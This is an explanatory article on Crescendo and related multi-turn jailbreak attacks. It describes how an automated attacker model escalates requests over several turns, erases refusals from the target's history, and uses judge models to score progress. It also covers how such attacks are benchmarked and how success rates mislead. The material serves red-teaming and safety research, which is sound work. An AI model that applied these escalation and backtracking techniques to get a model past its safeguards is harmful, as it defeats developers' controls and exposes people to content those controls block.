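# Automated Gradual Escalation Jailbreaks: Crescendo and Related Attacks

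## What a gradual escalation attack is

A gradual escalation attack is a method of getting an AI chat model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then approaches the restricted content over several messages, asking for slightly more each time and building on what the model has just written. The best-known version is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They performed it by hand against public chat services, then wrote a program, Crescendomation, that uses a second language model to carry out the attack.

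### Refusal and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and the model learns the dangerous material along with the rest. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company that releases a product containing such a model also releases the model's harmful capabilities, whether it means to or not.

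Models learn to refuse in a later stage, post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Typically, people or other models compare candidate answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. For some requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports that the company post-trained the model towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and that it engages crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and run adversarial tests.

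A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are possible because post-training changes what a model tends to do but does not reliably remove what it learned before. In a blog post about Crescendo, Microsoft gives examples of results that range from silly, such as an assistant that talks like a pirate, to serious, such as detailed instructions for illegal activities.

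Commercial services usually supplement the model's training with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message) and filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A request can fail because the model refuses it or because a filter blocks it, so an attack on a finished product has to get past both.

### Why the model rereads the conversation

A language model stores nothing about a chat between messages. The software around it keeps the transcript, called the conversation history, and sends all of it, including the model's own replies, with every new message as one long text to continue. This lets a user write "say more about the second one" and get a sensible answer. Tools that test chat models have to do the same. In PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing kit, Lopez Munoz and colleagues included a component that automatically adds the existing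 history to each request.

A model's reply to the eighth message in a conversation also depends on the seven earlier exchanges. The model wrote most of that text, since replies are usually longer than questions. An attacker who can steer the early replies can therefore shape the text that the model's later replies build on.

The attack depends on conversation history. Russinovich and colleagues list this as a limitation, writing that systems without a history feature "may inherently have more resilience". In *Crescendo*, a later account for a general technical readership, Russinovich and Salem (2025) state outright that the automated attack is not effective on such systems. Removing history is of little use as a defence for a chat product, which needs it to hold a conversation.

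### Disguised, repeated and escalating requests

Suppose a school offers its pupils a tutoring assistant that the developer has trained never to write essays for them. A pupil directly asks it for an essay on the causes of the revolutions of 1848, and the assistant refuses.

One option is to disguise the request. The pupil might ask the assistant to play a historian dictating to a secretary, put the request in code, or write it in a language that the safety training barely covered. Researchers call this a single-turn attack because it relies on a single message. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Other examples include the "Do Anything Now" prompts that users shared for ChatGPT, and attacks in which a computer searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply.

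The pupil can also send the request, read the refusal, reword the request and send it again in a fresh chat, as often as it takes. Programs such as PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) do this by having a language model write the requests. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025), a survey of attack methods, calls these attacks iterative and notes that they don't draw on a rich history with the target. They only keep track of earlier versions of the same request.

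An attack on Gandalf, a chatbot from the security company Lakera, shows how lopsided that arrangement is. Gandalf is set up to keep a password secret, and players try to get it to reveal the password. Lopez Munoz and colleagues built an automated attacker to play the game. The attacker kept a log of the exchange and used it to refine its messages, while Gandalf kept no record and treated every message as the first. The attacker extracted the passwords for the first four of the game's ten levels.

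In a gradual escalation attack, the pupil stays in one chat and never asks for an essay. The first message asks what historians regard as the main causes of the revolutions, a question a tutoring assistant is meant to answer. The pupil then asks for a paragraph on the second cause in the list, then for similar paragraphs on the others, then for the order that would make the best argument, and finally for linking sentences and a title. The result is a complete essay, although each message after the first asked only for a modest addition to what the assistant had already written.

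The term "multi-turn attacks" can be misleading. Purpura and colleagues use it for both persistent rewording and escalating conversation, because both involve several messages. But the target receives each reworded request as a new one-turn conversation, however many times the attacker has tried before. A result for "multi-turn attacks" may therefore concern either method.

### What sets escalation apart

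Three features together distinguish the attack: a harmless opening, small increments, and reference to the model's own replies.

The attack starts harmlessly and escalates in small steps so that the model has no reason to refuse for as long as possible. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of attack conversations, points out that many safety filters judge each message in isolation, so an attacker can often obtain indirectly what a filter would block as a single request. Microsoft had the same problem when protecting its own products. Its standard input filters could not detect an intent to jailbreak, because no single message was a threat, keywords were not enough to identify the attack, and the pattern became clear only when the messages were considered together.

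Russinovich and colleagues describe the inputs at one point as completely innocuous and in their conclusion as "primarily benign". The second description is safer, because the last few messages of an escalation seem harmless only to a reader who has not seen the earlier ones. In the tutoring example, a request for linking sentences and a title is innocent on its own, but not to someone who has read the paragraphs that came before it.

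Crescendo differs from related attacks most clearly in that its prompts refer to the model's own replies. The attacker writes "the second one" or "turn that into a list", and the model's earlier text supplies the content, so the attacker seldom has to name the restricted material. Microsoft says that basing each step on what the model just generated removes many of the signals that would ordinarily expose an attack.

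Some related methods have one or two of these features but not all three. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's input with a hundred or more examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It also relies on accumulated context, but the attacker supplies that context and it is openly harmful. The Contextual Interaction Attack uses a series of preparatory questions, but according to Russinovich and colleagues, it writes them all in advance with one call to a language model, so it cannot adapt them to the target's replies. Other attacks exploit the conversation history with little escalation. Purpura and colleagues cite a two-step attack in which a tester asked a model for an essay on the terrible health effects of a herbicide and then for an essay taking the opposite side.

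### Attacker, target and judge

Any study of these attacks involves three roles: an attacker that writes the messages, a target model that answers them, and a judge that decides whether an answer fulfils the restricted task. The names for these roles vary between papers. *PsychoPass*, for example, has an adversarial bot, an objective bot and a scoring bot.

A person can be the attacker or the judge. In the earliest Crescendo trials, the researchers typed the messages themselves. In an automated attack, a language model (the attacker model) writes them. The judge is usually a language model too, sometimes with a human check. One model can fill several roles. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as attacker and judge, and in some experiments as the target as well.

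If the tutoring assistant produces a very full outline in complete sentences, two reasonable judges could disagree about whether it has written the essay. A reported success rate therefore depends on where the judge drew the line.

Crescendo needs only black-box access, meaning the attacker sees the target's replies and nothing else. Attacks that search for a string of odd characters mostly need white-box access, because the attacker must have the model's weights, the numbers set by training, to compute which change to the input would help. Companies that sell access to closed models do not release the weights. Crescendo can be carried out through a chat window, and the automated version needs only an API, the interface through which one program sends messages to another.

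That low requirement is a reason to take the attack seriously. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written by Microsoft's testing team, reports that simple techniques often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. It lists Crescendo among the simple techniques that succeed against a wide range of models. It also reports that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more than computed strings do, despite the attention researchers have given to computed strings.

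### Origin and release

Russinovich and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint on 2 April 2024. They had already notified OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their own employer, and had delayed publication for three months so that each could prepare. They sent the companies worked examples and the Crescendomation tool, confirmed receipt, and in some cases contacted several people at the same company. They report that no company complained or asked for more time, and that one worked with them to improve its filters.

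Microsoft updated the software behind its Copilot assistants in response. It said that Crescendo defeats the controls on what a model will write but does not directly threaten the privacy of other users or the security of the system that runs the model.

The researchers released Crescendomation to the public as part of PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit. One objection is that anyone, including attackers, can download it. The researchers argue that existing protections concentrated on single-turn attacks and overlooked a method that ordinary users could easily exploit, so developers needed a way to find the weakness in their own systems. The manual trials support at least the premise that the attack is easy without the tool. The tool lets both attackers and developers run the attack in greater volume.

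Russinovich and colleagues last revised the preprint in February 2025 and published the paper that August at the 34th USENIX Security Symposium, a major academic conference on computer security.

### Why developers attack their own models

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. For single-turn attacks, a developer can keep a fixed list of known bad prompts and run every new model through it. This does not work for an escalating conversation, because the follow-up messages depend on the model's replies. For example, "Expand on the second cause" is useless if the model gave only one. Russinovich and colleagues argue that their tool is needed because the benchmarks of the time covered only single-turn jailbreaks, while a program that writes each message in response to the last reply can also test escalating attacks. They also suggest training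 later models on the conversations it generates, so that those models learn to resist such attacks.

Scale is the other reason. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the growth in volume and scope had made fully manual testing impractical. Their team built PyRIT so that the same people could test more.

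Crescendo has since become a routine part of such testing. The documentation for Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, which runs PyRIT's attacks for customers, lists it among the available strategies. It recommends automated scans when a team chooses a model, when it upgrades or fine-tunes one, and before it puts an application into use. Microsoft (2025) extended the service to AI agents in November 2025 and said it offered more than twenty attack strategies. Academic groups also use the public code. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of safety training, ran Crescendomation against four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

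Model developers now measure a model's behaviour over a conversation separately from its responses to single prompts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests under different headings. A month earlier, Anthropic revised its tracking and surveillance tests for Claude Sonnet 5 so that the multi-turn evaluations kept pace with changing adversarial behaviour.

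Automated testing does not replace people, however. Microsoft warns in its documentation that false positives are always possible because the service uses generative models to score the attacks, and advises teams to review the results before acting on them. Purpura and colleagues cite earlier work in which panels of human testers found multi-turn attacks far beyond what the automated methods in the comparison could find.

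## How the automated attack works

A person who runs Crescendo by hand reads each reply, thinks of a follow-up, rewords any message the model refuses, and decides when the task is done. Crescendomation uses language models to do these steps. Russinovich and colleagues present the program in 21 lines of pseudocode. Its inputs are a task in plain words, a target model, an attacker model, a judge model, and limits on the number of rounds per run and the number of runs. The attacker model sends one message per round. Unless they note otherwise, the researchers allowed ten rounds per run and carried out ten independent runs per task.

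### Two histories

Each run starts with two empty records. One is the target's conversation history, which holds messages and replies in full. The other is the attacker model's record, which holds every message so far, short summaries of the target's replies, and the judges' verdicts. The target never receives this second record.

The program keeps one record for the attacker model and another for the target. When the target refuses a message, the program leaves that message in the attacker's record, so the next attempt can take the failed wording into account. It deletes the message from the target's history, so the target answers the next one as if the refusal had never happened.

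To save space, the attacker model receives only the latest reply in full, along with summaries of the earlier ones. Its standing instructions describe how Crescendo works and include examples of successful attacks.

### One round, step by step

The attacker model receives the task, its own record and the target's last reply. It returns the next message for the target and a summary of that reply. In the first round there is no reply, so it only writes an opening question.

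The program adds the message to the target's history, sends that history to the target and collects the reply. It also copies the message into the attacker's record. A model called the Refusal Judge then checks whether the target refused. If it did, or if a content filter intervened, the program backtracks by deleting the message from the target's history, then adds one to its count of refusals and moves on to the next round. A person can do much the same in ChatGPT by editing and resending a message, as the researchers did in their manual trials.

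If the target answered, its reply goes into the target's conversation history and a judge compares the reply with the task. The judge returns a yes-or-no success flag, a percentage and an explanation. The flag will usually be "no" until the last step, so the percentage is useful during the run. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives the attacker model some evidence that its last message helped.

A second judge then checks the first judge's explanation. The first judge is itself a safety-trained model, and Russinovich and colleagues found that it sometimes accepted that a reply fulfilled the task but marked the attempt as a failure because the reply broke safety rules. The second judge reverses the verdict when it finds this reasoning. The researchers say this greatly reduces wrongly recorded failures but adds a smaller number of new errors, both false successes and false failures. As a last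 check, they read the highest-scoring results themselves.

The program adds the verdict and the summary to the attacker's record, and the next round begins.

The attacker model's own safety training can also interfere with the attack. GPT-4, which wrote the messages in these experiments, sometimes resisted or refused requests to produce an attack. A run that fails for this reason is not evidence that the target is safe, so a low success rate can reflect the attacker's resistance as well as the target's robustness.

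### Where the pseudocode and the description part

The printed pseudocode does not quite match the paper's description of the program, and some of the differences affect how to interpret the settings.

In the pseudocode, a refused message still uses up a round. If the target refuses three times in a ten-round run, at most seven exchanges remain in its history. The paper also sets a limit of ten backtracks, but under this rule a ten-round run always ends before the limit can take effect.

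The actual program may count rounds and backtracks separately. In one test of defences, Russinovich and colleagues kept the limit at ten rounds but raised the number of backtracks allowed from ten to twenty. That change would make no difference under the pseudocode, but testing it makes sense if a backtrack gives the attacker another try at the same round.

In the pseudocode, the run continues after the backtracking allowance runs out, but the program then treats a refusal like any other reply, adding it to the target's history and having the judges score it. A run with "zero backtracks" therefore keeps every refusal in the conversation. The researchers compared allowances of zero, five and ten, and found that the benefit of backtracking depended on the task.

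The pseudocode differs from the text in two smaller ways, which look like slips in the printed version. The text describes a cycle that continues until the attack succeeds, but the pseudocode runs through every round even after a success. The text also describes a log with a summary for each earlier question, but the pseudocode loses a summary whenever the target refuses. The attacker model writes its summary of the previous reply together with the next message, and if the target refuses that message, the program jumps to the next round before storing the summary. The attacker model would then have no account of the last useful reply.

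### A worked example

Suppose a reading-group app includes an assistant whose instructions forbid it to reveal how a novel ends. In the novel, one of three siblings has forged their father's will, and the reader learns which one in the last chapter. The attacker's task is to get the assistant to name the forger. The novel, the conversation and the scores are invented.

The first message is a question about the novel's main themes, and the assistant lists loyalty, inheritance and deceit. The judge scores this reply at 0 per cent because it reveals nothing. The second message is a question about how the theme of inheritance develops in the middle chapters, and the assistant describes what each sibling stands to gain from the will. The judge scores this reply at 20 per cent because it contains relevant material but no answer.

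The attacker model then escalates too quickly, asking in its third message which sibling the last chapter exposes. The assistant replies that it can't discuss the ending, and the Refusal Judge reports a refusal. The program deletes the third message from the assistant's history, leaving two exchanges about themes and motives. The attacker's record keeps all three messages, with the third marked as refused.

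In the fourth message, the attacker asks how the circumstances of each sibling the assistant has already described change during the book. The assistant explains that two of them reconcile and share the house, while the third, Clara, loses her share and moves abroad. A reader could guess who the forger is, but the assistant has not named them, and the judge gives the response a score of 60.

The fifth message is a request for a short character study of Clara that explains why she left. The assistant writes that she went abroad after her brothers discovered she had forged the will. The first judge gives a score of 100 but sets the flag to "failure", on the grounds that an assistant should not reveal endings. The second judge identifies the faulty reasoning and changes the flag to "success".

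| Round | Subject of the message | Score | Exchanges in the target's history | Messages in the attacker's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themes of the novel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Inheritance in the middle chapters | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Whom the last chapter exposes | Refused | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | How the siblings' circumstances change | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Why Clara left | 100 | 4 | 5 |

By the end, the assistant's history contains four exchanges and no sign that it ever refused. The fifth message also depends on the fourth reply, because it asks about Clara's departure, which the assistant first mentioned there.

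### What a run costs

A round without a refusal takes five model calls: one to the attacker model, one to the target and one to each of the three judges. A ten-round run needs at most 50 calls, and ten runs on one task need at most 500. A benchmark of 50 tasks could take up to 25,000 calls for a single target model.

A refused round takes only three calls because the program skips the two scoring judges, so the five rounds of the novel example take 23 calls. If the real program does not count refusals toward the round limit, ten backtracks could add 30 calls to a run and bring the maximum to 80. Stopping as soon as the attack succeeds reduces the number of calls. In *PsychoPass*, successful conversations ended early and lasted 3.3 turns on average.

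Only one of the five calls goes to the target. A full run therefore sends the target ten messages, but whoever runs the attack pays for 50 calls. Papers that compare the efficiency of attacks often count only the calls to the target. *PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026), for instance, defines an attack's budget this way.

The calls also get longer, because the target processes the whole conversation again each time. In the tenth round it processes nine earlier exchanges, and over a ten-round run without refusals the total is 45. Russinovich and colleagues compared attack methods on only two target models, citing high computing and API costs. They could not run 30 rounds against a defence that made the target write out extra reasoning, because the conversation would not fit into GPT-4's input limit.

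### The general loop

Crescendomation is one member of a large family. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of the research up to August 2026, identified 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods and wrote down a single loop meant to cover them all. It has the same three roles as Crescendomation, with the target under the name "victim", and it splits the attacker's work into two parts. A strategy update, μ, decides what kind of step should come next. A query policy, π, turns that decision into a message. For an attack that stays within one conversation, turn *t* has five steps:

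- Choose a strategy: σₜ ~ μ(· | σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁)
- Write a message: qₜ ~ π(· | T, Hₜ₋₁, σₜ)
- Get a reply: rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)
- Extend the history: Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}
- Score the result: sₜ = J(Oₜ, T)

Here T is the task, H the history, V the victim and J the judge. O is the text that the judge assesses, normally the latest reply. The sign "~" marks a random draw, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the score s reaches a threshold τ, and fails if no score reaches τ within N turns. The full version also covers attacks that run several conversations in parallel, share information between them and assemble the output from more than one conversation.

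Crescendomation fits the loop except that it backtracks, deleting refused messages from the target's history. In the formulas, the attacker and the victim read the same history, and no step removes anything from it. A backtrack could be described as a new branch from an earlier point, but Li and colleagues classify Crescendo as a single, unbranched conversation. The mismatch does little harm to their classification, but a programmer who built Crescendo from the formulas alone would leave every refusal in the target's history.

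Li and colleagues also distinguish the judge from the monitor, the safety mechanism that watches a deployed product. The judge is given the task from the start, whereas the monitor has to infer it from the messages. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) go further in *AMT-X*, saying that a real attacker would not ordinarily have feedback from an automatic evaluator. That seems doubtful for attacks of this type, because Crescendomation's judges need only the task and the target's replies, and an attacker has both.

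### Four ways to choose the next step

In Crescendo, the attacker model reads the last reply and the scores so far, then decides what to ask next. The program needs no preparation for a particular task and can use openings that nobody foresaw, as with Clara's departure. If the target refuses, the program can try a different approach.

The attacker model has only the final task to guide it, so it can follow an interesting reply away from the subject. Bhuiya and colleagues report seeing this drift extensively in Crescendo. Shen and colleagues object that two runs of the same attack can diverge, which makes it hard to tell which part of the method produced a success. Both groups were presenting rival designs and had a reason to stress Crescendo's faults, but the divergence follows from how the program works. Two models take turns reading each other's output, and both answer with some randomness,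 so a small difference in the second round can lead to a different conversation by the sixth.

In a fixed-schedule attack, the designer writes the whole sequence in advance, with each message more direct or more sensitive than the one before, and the program sends it regardless of the replies. Li and colleagues give two examples, MRCJ and EMRA, an attack from a paper on the CoopGuard defence. Such attacks need little compute because no attacker model has to run between turns, and other researchers can repeat them exactly. They are also useful for controlled experiments. MRCJ keeps the number of turns and the severity of the last request constant and varies only how steeply the sequence escalates, so any difference in results should come from the steepness.

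A schedule cannot adapt well when the target resists. In the novel example, it would send the question about the last chapter, receive a refusal, and then send a more direct question with the refusal still in the conversation history. It also cannot safely refer to the target's replies. Russinovich and colleagues had this problem when they took questions that had worked on one model and replayed them to another. Some of the questions referred to text that the second model had never written, so the researchers treated the results as a lower bound on how well the attack transfers.

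In PLAGUE, the system that Bhuiya and colleagues built, the attacker model writes a series of steps towards the task before the conversation begins, using examples of plans that worked for earlier tasks. The program sets the last step aside, because it is always close to the task, and uses the others to build up the conversation. A scorer marks each reply against the current step instead of the final goal, and the program backtracks if the mark is too low. Once the planned steps are complete, a separate finishing stage repeatedly attempts the task from that point in the conversation.

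Scoring each step against its own aim limits drift. An early question about a novel's themes would score 0 against the goal of naming the forger, but could get full marks as the first step of a plan. Planning also makes it easier to try different routes, since the program can request another plan before messaging the target.

A plan still depends on guesses about what the target will say, so Bhuiya and colleagues let the attacker model adapt each planned step to the conversation, which brings back some of the improvisation. Their program also adds successful plans to a library as it runs. This complicates measurement, because its performance on a late task may depend on which earlier tasks it solved, whereas ten separate runs of Crescendomation do not affect one another.

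Shen and colleagues' attack program is a state machine, which moves between named phases according to explicit rules. Each phase has an objective, a maximum number of turns and a rule for when to leave. In the early phases, the program probes the target's limits and looks for contradictions in its answers. In the later ones, it reframes the request and extracts the content. A separate model assesses how strongly the target refused in each reply, how far it cooperated and how much it disclosed, and these assessments determine whether the program changes phase. Within a phase, the attacker model draws on a library of 31 techniques.

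This structure lets researchers stop the attack after a chosen phase and measure what the remaining phases contribute, which is difficult when the attacker makes up every step. It also gives the program more information about each reply. Shen and colleagues call the signals in earlier attacks coarse, citing Crescendo's yes-or-no refusal check. That is a little unfair to Crescendomation, which also passes a percentage to the attacker model, though this measures only progress on the task.

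Phases require more design work than the other methods because someone has to write the objectives, techniques and rules. The system may also never try an attack that would have worked in a different order. Shen and colleagues say that the same conversation always leads to the same choice of phase, which is true if the component that reads the replies interprets them the same way each time. But the attacker and the target still produce varying text, so two runs will seldom contain the same conversation.

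The four designs can be combined. For example, PLAGUE can use Crescendo as its finishing stage, and a phase is in effect a loose plan that includes feedback. Li and colleagues therefore allow a method to have several labels. They list Crescendo both among attacks that escalate a dialogue and among those that adjust their strategy based on feedback. Testing whether the more elaborate designs succeed more often requires comparing them using the same models, tasks and judges.

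### One name, several programs

Later papers often report results under the name "Crescendo", but the programs they use differ in the attacker, the limits and the definition of success. One of them doesn't use an attacker model to write messages during the conversation.

*PsychoPass* used the version in PyRIT but allowed only eight turns and two backtracks. Its attacker was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and its judge was the much larger gpt-oss-120b. An attack counted as successful if the judge's score was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

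*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* ran the attack with third-party code, also over eight turns, but used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacker. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the attack succeeded if any reply in the conversation was harmful. The judge's scale runs in the opposite direction from Crescendomation's, and a score of 5 or below means the attack worked.

The version in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) differs most from the original. The paper is about unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Its Crescendo is a five-turn script. The first four turns come from a bank of messages prepared for the subject, and the fifth is a multiple-choice question. The program can substitute a different message at most twice. The researchers check which of the four answer letters the target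 assigns the highest probability, rather than having a judge model read the answer. Diamant and colleagues say they used the official open-source implementation, but the procedure they describe is closer to a fixed schedule than to the program in the original paper.

| Study | Turns per run | Retries after refusal | Source of the messages | What counts as success | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
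| Russinovich and colleagues | 10 | 10 backtracks | GPT-4 | GPT-4 judges flag at least one reply | 10 per task |
| *PsychoPass* | 8 | 2 backtracks | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b gives a score above 0.8 | 2 per task |
| *Reasoning Structure Matters* | 8 | No limit given | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini finds any reply harmful | 1 per task |
| Diamant and colleagues | 5, scripted | 2 substitutions | Prepared bank | Correct letter is the most probable of four | 1 per question |

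These differences can raise or lower a success rate. A weaker attacker model, fewer turns, and fewer backtracks should each lower it. Russinovich and colleagues say that Crescendomation's performance depends more on the attacker than on the judges. The number of turns is also ambiguous, because with two refusals, an eight-turn limit allows six answered messages if refusals count toward the limit and eight if they don't.

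The success rule can matter just as much. The attack on the reading-group assistant succeeds in round five with a threshold of 0.8, but with a threshold of 0.5 it succeeds in round four, before the assistant has named anyone. Shen and colleagues applied a lenient and a strict rule to the same attacks and got success rates that differed by up to 33 percentage points. They warn that published rates for different attacks are not directly comparable, because the judges, success criteria and target model versions vary.

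Another problem with the multiple-choice version is that a model that knows nothing about the subject will pick the right letter about a quarter of the time. A score of 25 per cent on that test therefore suggests that the attack recovered no knowledge, whereas a rate of 25 per cent per run in Crescendomation would mean that one conversation in four produced the restricted content.

Comparisons within one paper are safer because the settings stay the same. *Reasoning Structure Matters* ran its eight-turn version against four differently trained variants of each model, so the attacker and judge alone cannot explain why one variant resisted better than another. The difference could still be due to chance. With ten tasks and one run on each, a different outcome in one conversation changes the attack's success rate against a model by ten percentage points.

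## The original experiments and what their success rates mean

Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo on models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 and LLaMA-2. Developers have since replaced all of them, so the results record how well the attack worked when it was new. The researchers ran the attack both by hand and with a program, and separately tested how earlier text changes a model's next words and how well added defences resist the attack.

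### Attacks by hand

The researchers read several companies' AI guidelines and wrote 15 tasks that would violate those guidelines, covering illegal activities, self-harm, misinformation, sexual content, profanity, sexism, hate speech and violence. They tried ten of the tasks by hand on six systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, Gemini with Gemini Pro, Gemini Advanced with Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's chat service with Claude 2 and then Claude 3, and LLaMA-2 70b Chat. They made up to four attempts per task. They used backtracking in most attempts, and started a new chat where a service had no edit function.

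The researchers recorded a success in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and system. The exception was a drug-making task on Gemini Ultra. In two of the successes, both on Gemini Pro, the model wrote the content but a filter on the service's output caught it, so the attacks got past the model's training but not the finished product. The researchers confirmed these two results by using the model through an API without the filter. An early version of the paper is slightly inconsistent, since its introduction calls Claude 2 totally resistant to a task that its results table marks as a success.

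The researchers also tried harder variations. They tailored a text to the residents of one city, added a second kind of restricted content in the same chat, and got ChatGPT and Gemini to produce images that the services would have refused to make if asked directly.

In the manual tests, the people typing had invented the attack, and a success on the fourth attempt counted as much as one on the first, so 59 out of 60 is not a success rate in the usual sense. The tests are closer to what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a critique of how researchers compare attacks. An existence proof demonstrates that a failure is possible without measuring how often it happens.

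### Fifteen tasks, ten runs each

The automated tests come closer to measuring success rates. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendomation on all 15 tasks against five models at its usual settings of ten runs per task and ten rounds per run, with GPT-4 as attacker and judge. For comparison, they also sent each model the bare task description ten times.

| Target model | Tasks with at least one success in ten runs | Lowest success rate per run on any task | Result of asking directly |
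|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 15 | 0% | Failed on most tasks |
| GPT-4 | 15 of 15 | 20% | Worked on some tasks |
| Gemini Pro | 15 of 15 | 60% | Worked on 4 tasks |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 of 15 | At least 10% | Worked on 1 task |
| LLaMA-2 70b | 13 of 15 | 0% | Failed on every task |

A jailbreak has to get a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, so the direct requests serve as a baseline. Gemini Pro carried out four of the tasks at least once when asked directly, so a Crescendo success on those four is weak evidence of a jailbreak. LLaMA-2 70b refused all 150 direct requests but carried out 13 tasks under Crescendo, which is much stronger evidence that the conversation caused it to comply.

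The tasks also varied in difficulty. Against GPT-4, the attack succeeded in every run on three misinformation tasks and on a story scene in which one character cuts another with a knife. It did much worse on explicit sexual content, a toxin recipe and an article praising self-harm. Knife fights are common in published fiction, so writing one probably doesn't break a reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in another study's test set. Of its ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. An average success rate weights every task equally, so easy or harmless tasks can raise it without showing much about how well the attack works on dangerous ones.

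Ten runs also leave a wide margin of error for any single task. Two successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, and ten failures with a true rate of up to about 26 per cent. The researchers call LLaMA-2 fully resistant on two tasks. They had already succeeded by hand against the same model on one of them, a hate-speech manifesto, so the automated attacker's failure there does not prove that the model could withstand Crescendo.

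### Turns, refusals, transfer and model size

Russinovich and colleagues say that most tasks take fewer than five messages. They also list the fewest turns needed across ten runs for each of the 75 combinations of task and target model. This minimum favours the attack, because one quick success determines the figure even if the other nine runs took eight turns or failed.

In 13 of the 75 combinations, the minimum number of turns needed was one, so those runs involved no escalation. The target may have been willing to do the task anyway, the opening message may have been too close to the task to be harmless, or the judges may have been generous. In each case, the success counts towards the multi-turn attack's results, but these successes provide little evidence about the effect of using several turns.

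Success rates also don't show how often the target refused. With backtracking, an attack counts as a success whether the target refuses four times before complying or never refuses. The benefit of backtracking depended on the task, so the proportions of these two cases probably vary by task too.

To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers sent GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the unchanged questions from successful attacks on other models. The questions worked for most tasks, and on one misinformation task they succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. On the manifesto and the explicit scene, the rate fell to nearly zero. Attacks written for the particular target did better overall. The low rates are partly due to questions that referred to the first model's replies, which the new target had not given. Still, the pattern suggests that adapting the questions to the target matters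 most on hard tasks, and that almost any related sequence works where a model offers little resistance.

The researchers also compared the largest and smallest versions of LLaMA-2, with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attack failed on the same two tasks against both models and succeeded on every other task in at least two of ten runs. The researchers had not expected such similar results and concluded that vulnerability in the LLaMA-2 models does not correlate with size. That conclusion is reasonable for this family, but it rests on two models from one developer, and ten runs per task could easily miss a moderate difference between them.

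### Two ways to count success

Because the researchers had chosen the first 15 tasks themselves, they also used tasks from two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. They ran 50 AdvBench tasks against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and 100 randomly chosen HarmBench tasks against GPT-4. The HarmBench comparison included many-shot jailbreaking, which they describe as the best rival attack overall.

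| Target and tasks | Attack | Success rate per run | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50 AdvBench tasks | Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro, 50 AdvBench tasks | Crescendo | 82.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4, 100 HarmBench tasks | Crescendo | 63.2% | 91% |
| GPT-4, 100 HarmBench tasks | Many-shot jailbreaking | 38.9% | 70% |

The per-run column gives the share of all runs that succeeded. The at-least-once column gives the share of tasks on which one or more of the ten runs succeeded, and it is never lower than the per-run rate.

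The difference can be very large. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of success on a task each time it runs. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 per cent, so it succeeds at least once with a probability of 89 per cent. At 5 per cent per run, the figure is still 40 per cent. If p is the chance per run and k is the number of runs:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

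The same formula applies to the manual results. A method with a 64 per cent chance of success on each attempt would be expected to succeed on 59 of 60 tasks if given four attempts per task.

The formula assumes that runs are independent. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of measurement problems in AI evaluation, that near-identical prompts, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks all produce different curves as the number of attempts rises. Crescendomation fits the assumption fairly well because its runs do not affect one another.

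The formula still gives the wrong answer when applied to the average rate from a whole benchmark, because success rates differ between tasks. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded almost every time on some tasks and never on nine. If every task had a 63.2 per cent chance of success per run, ten runs would succeed at least once on more than 99.99 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure was 91 per cent.

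For example, an attack that always works on half the tasks and never on the other half has a per-run success rate of 50 per cent, as does one that works half the time on every task. But over ten runs, the first succeeds at least once on 50 per cent of tasks and the second on 99.9 per cent.

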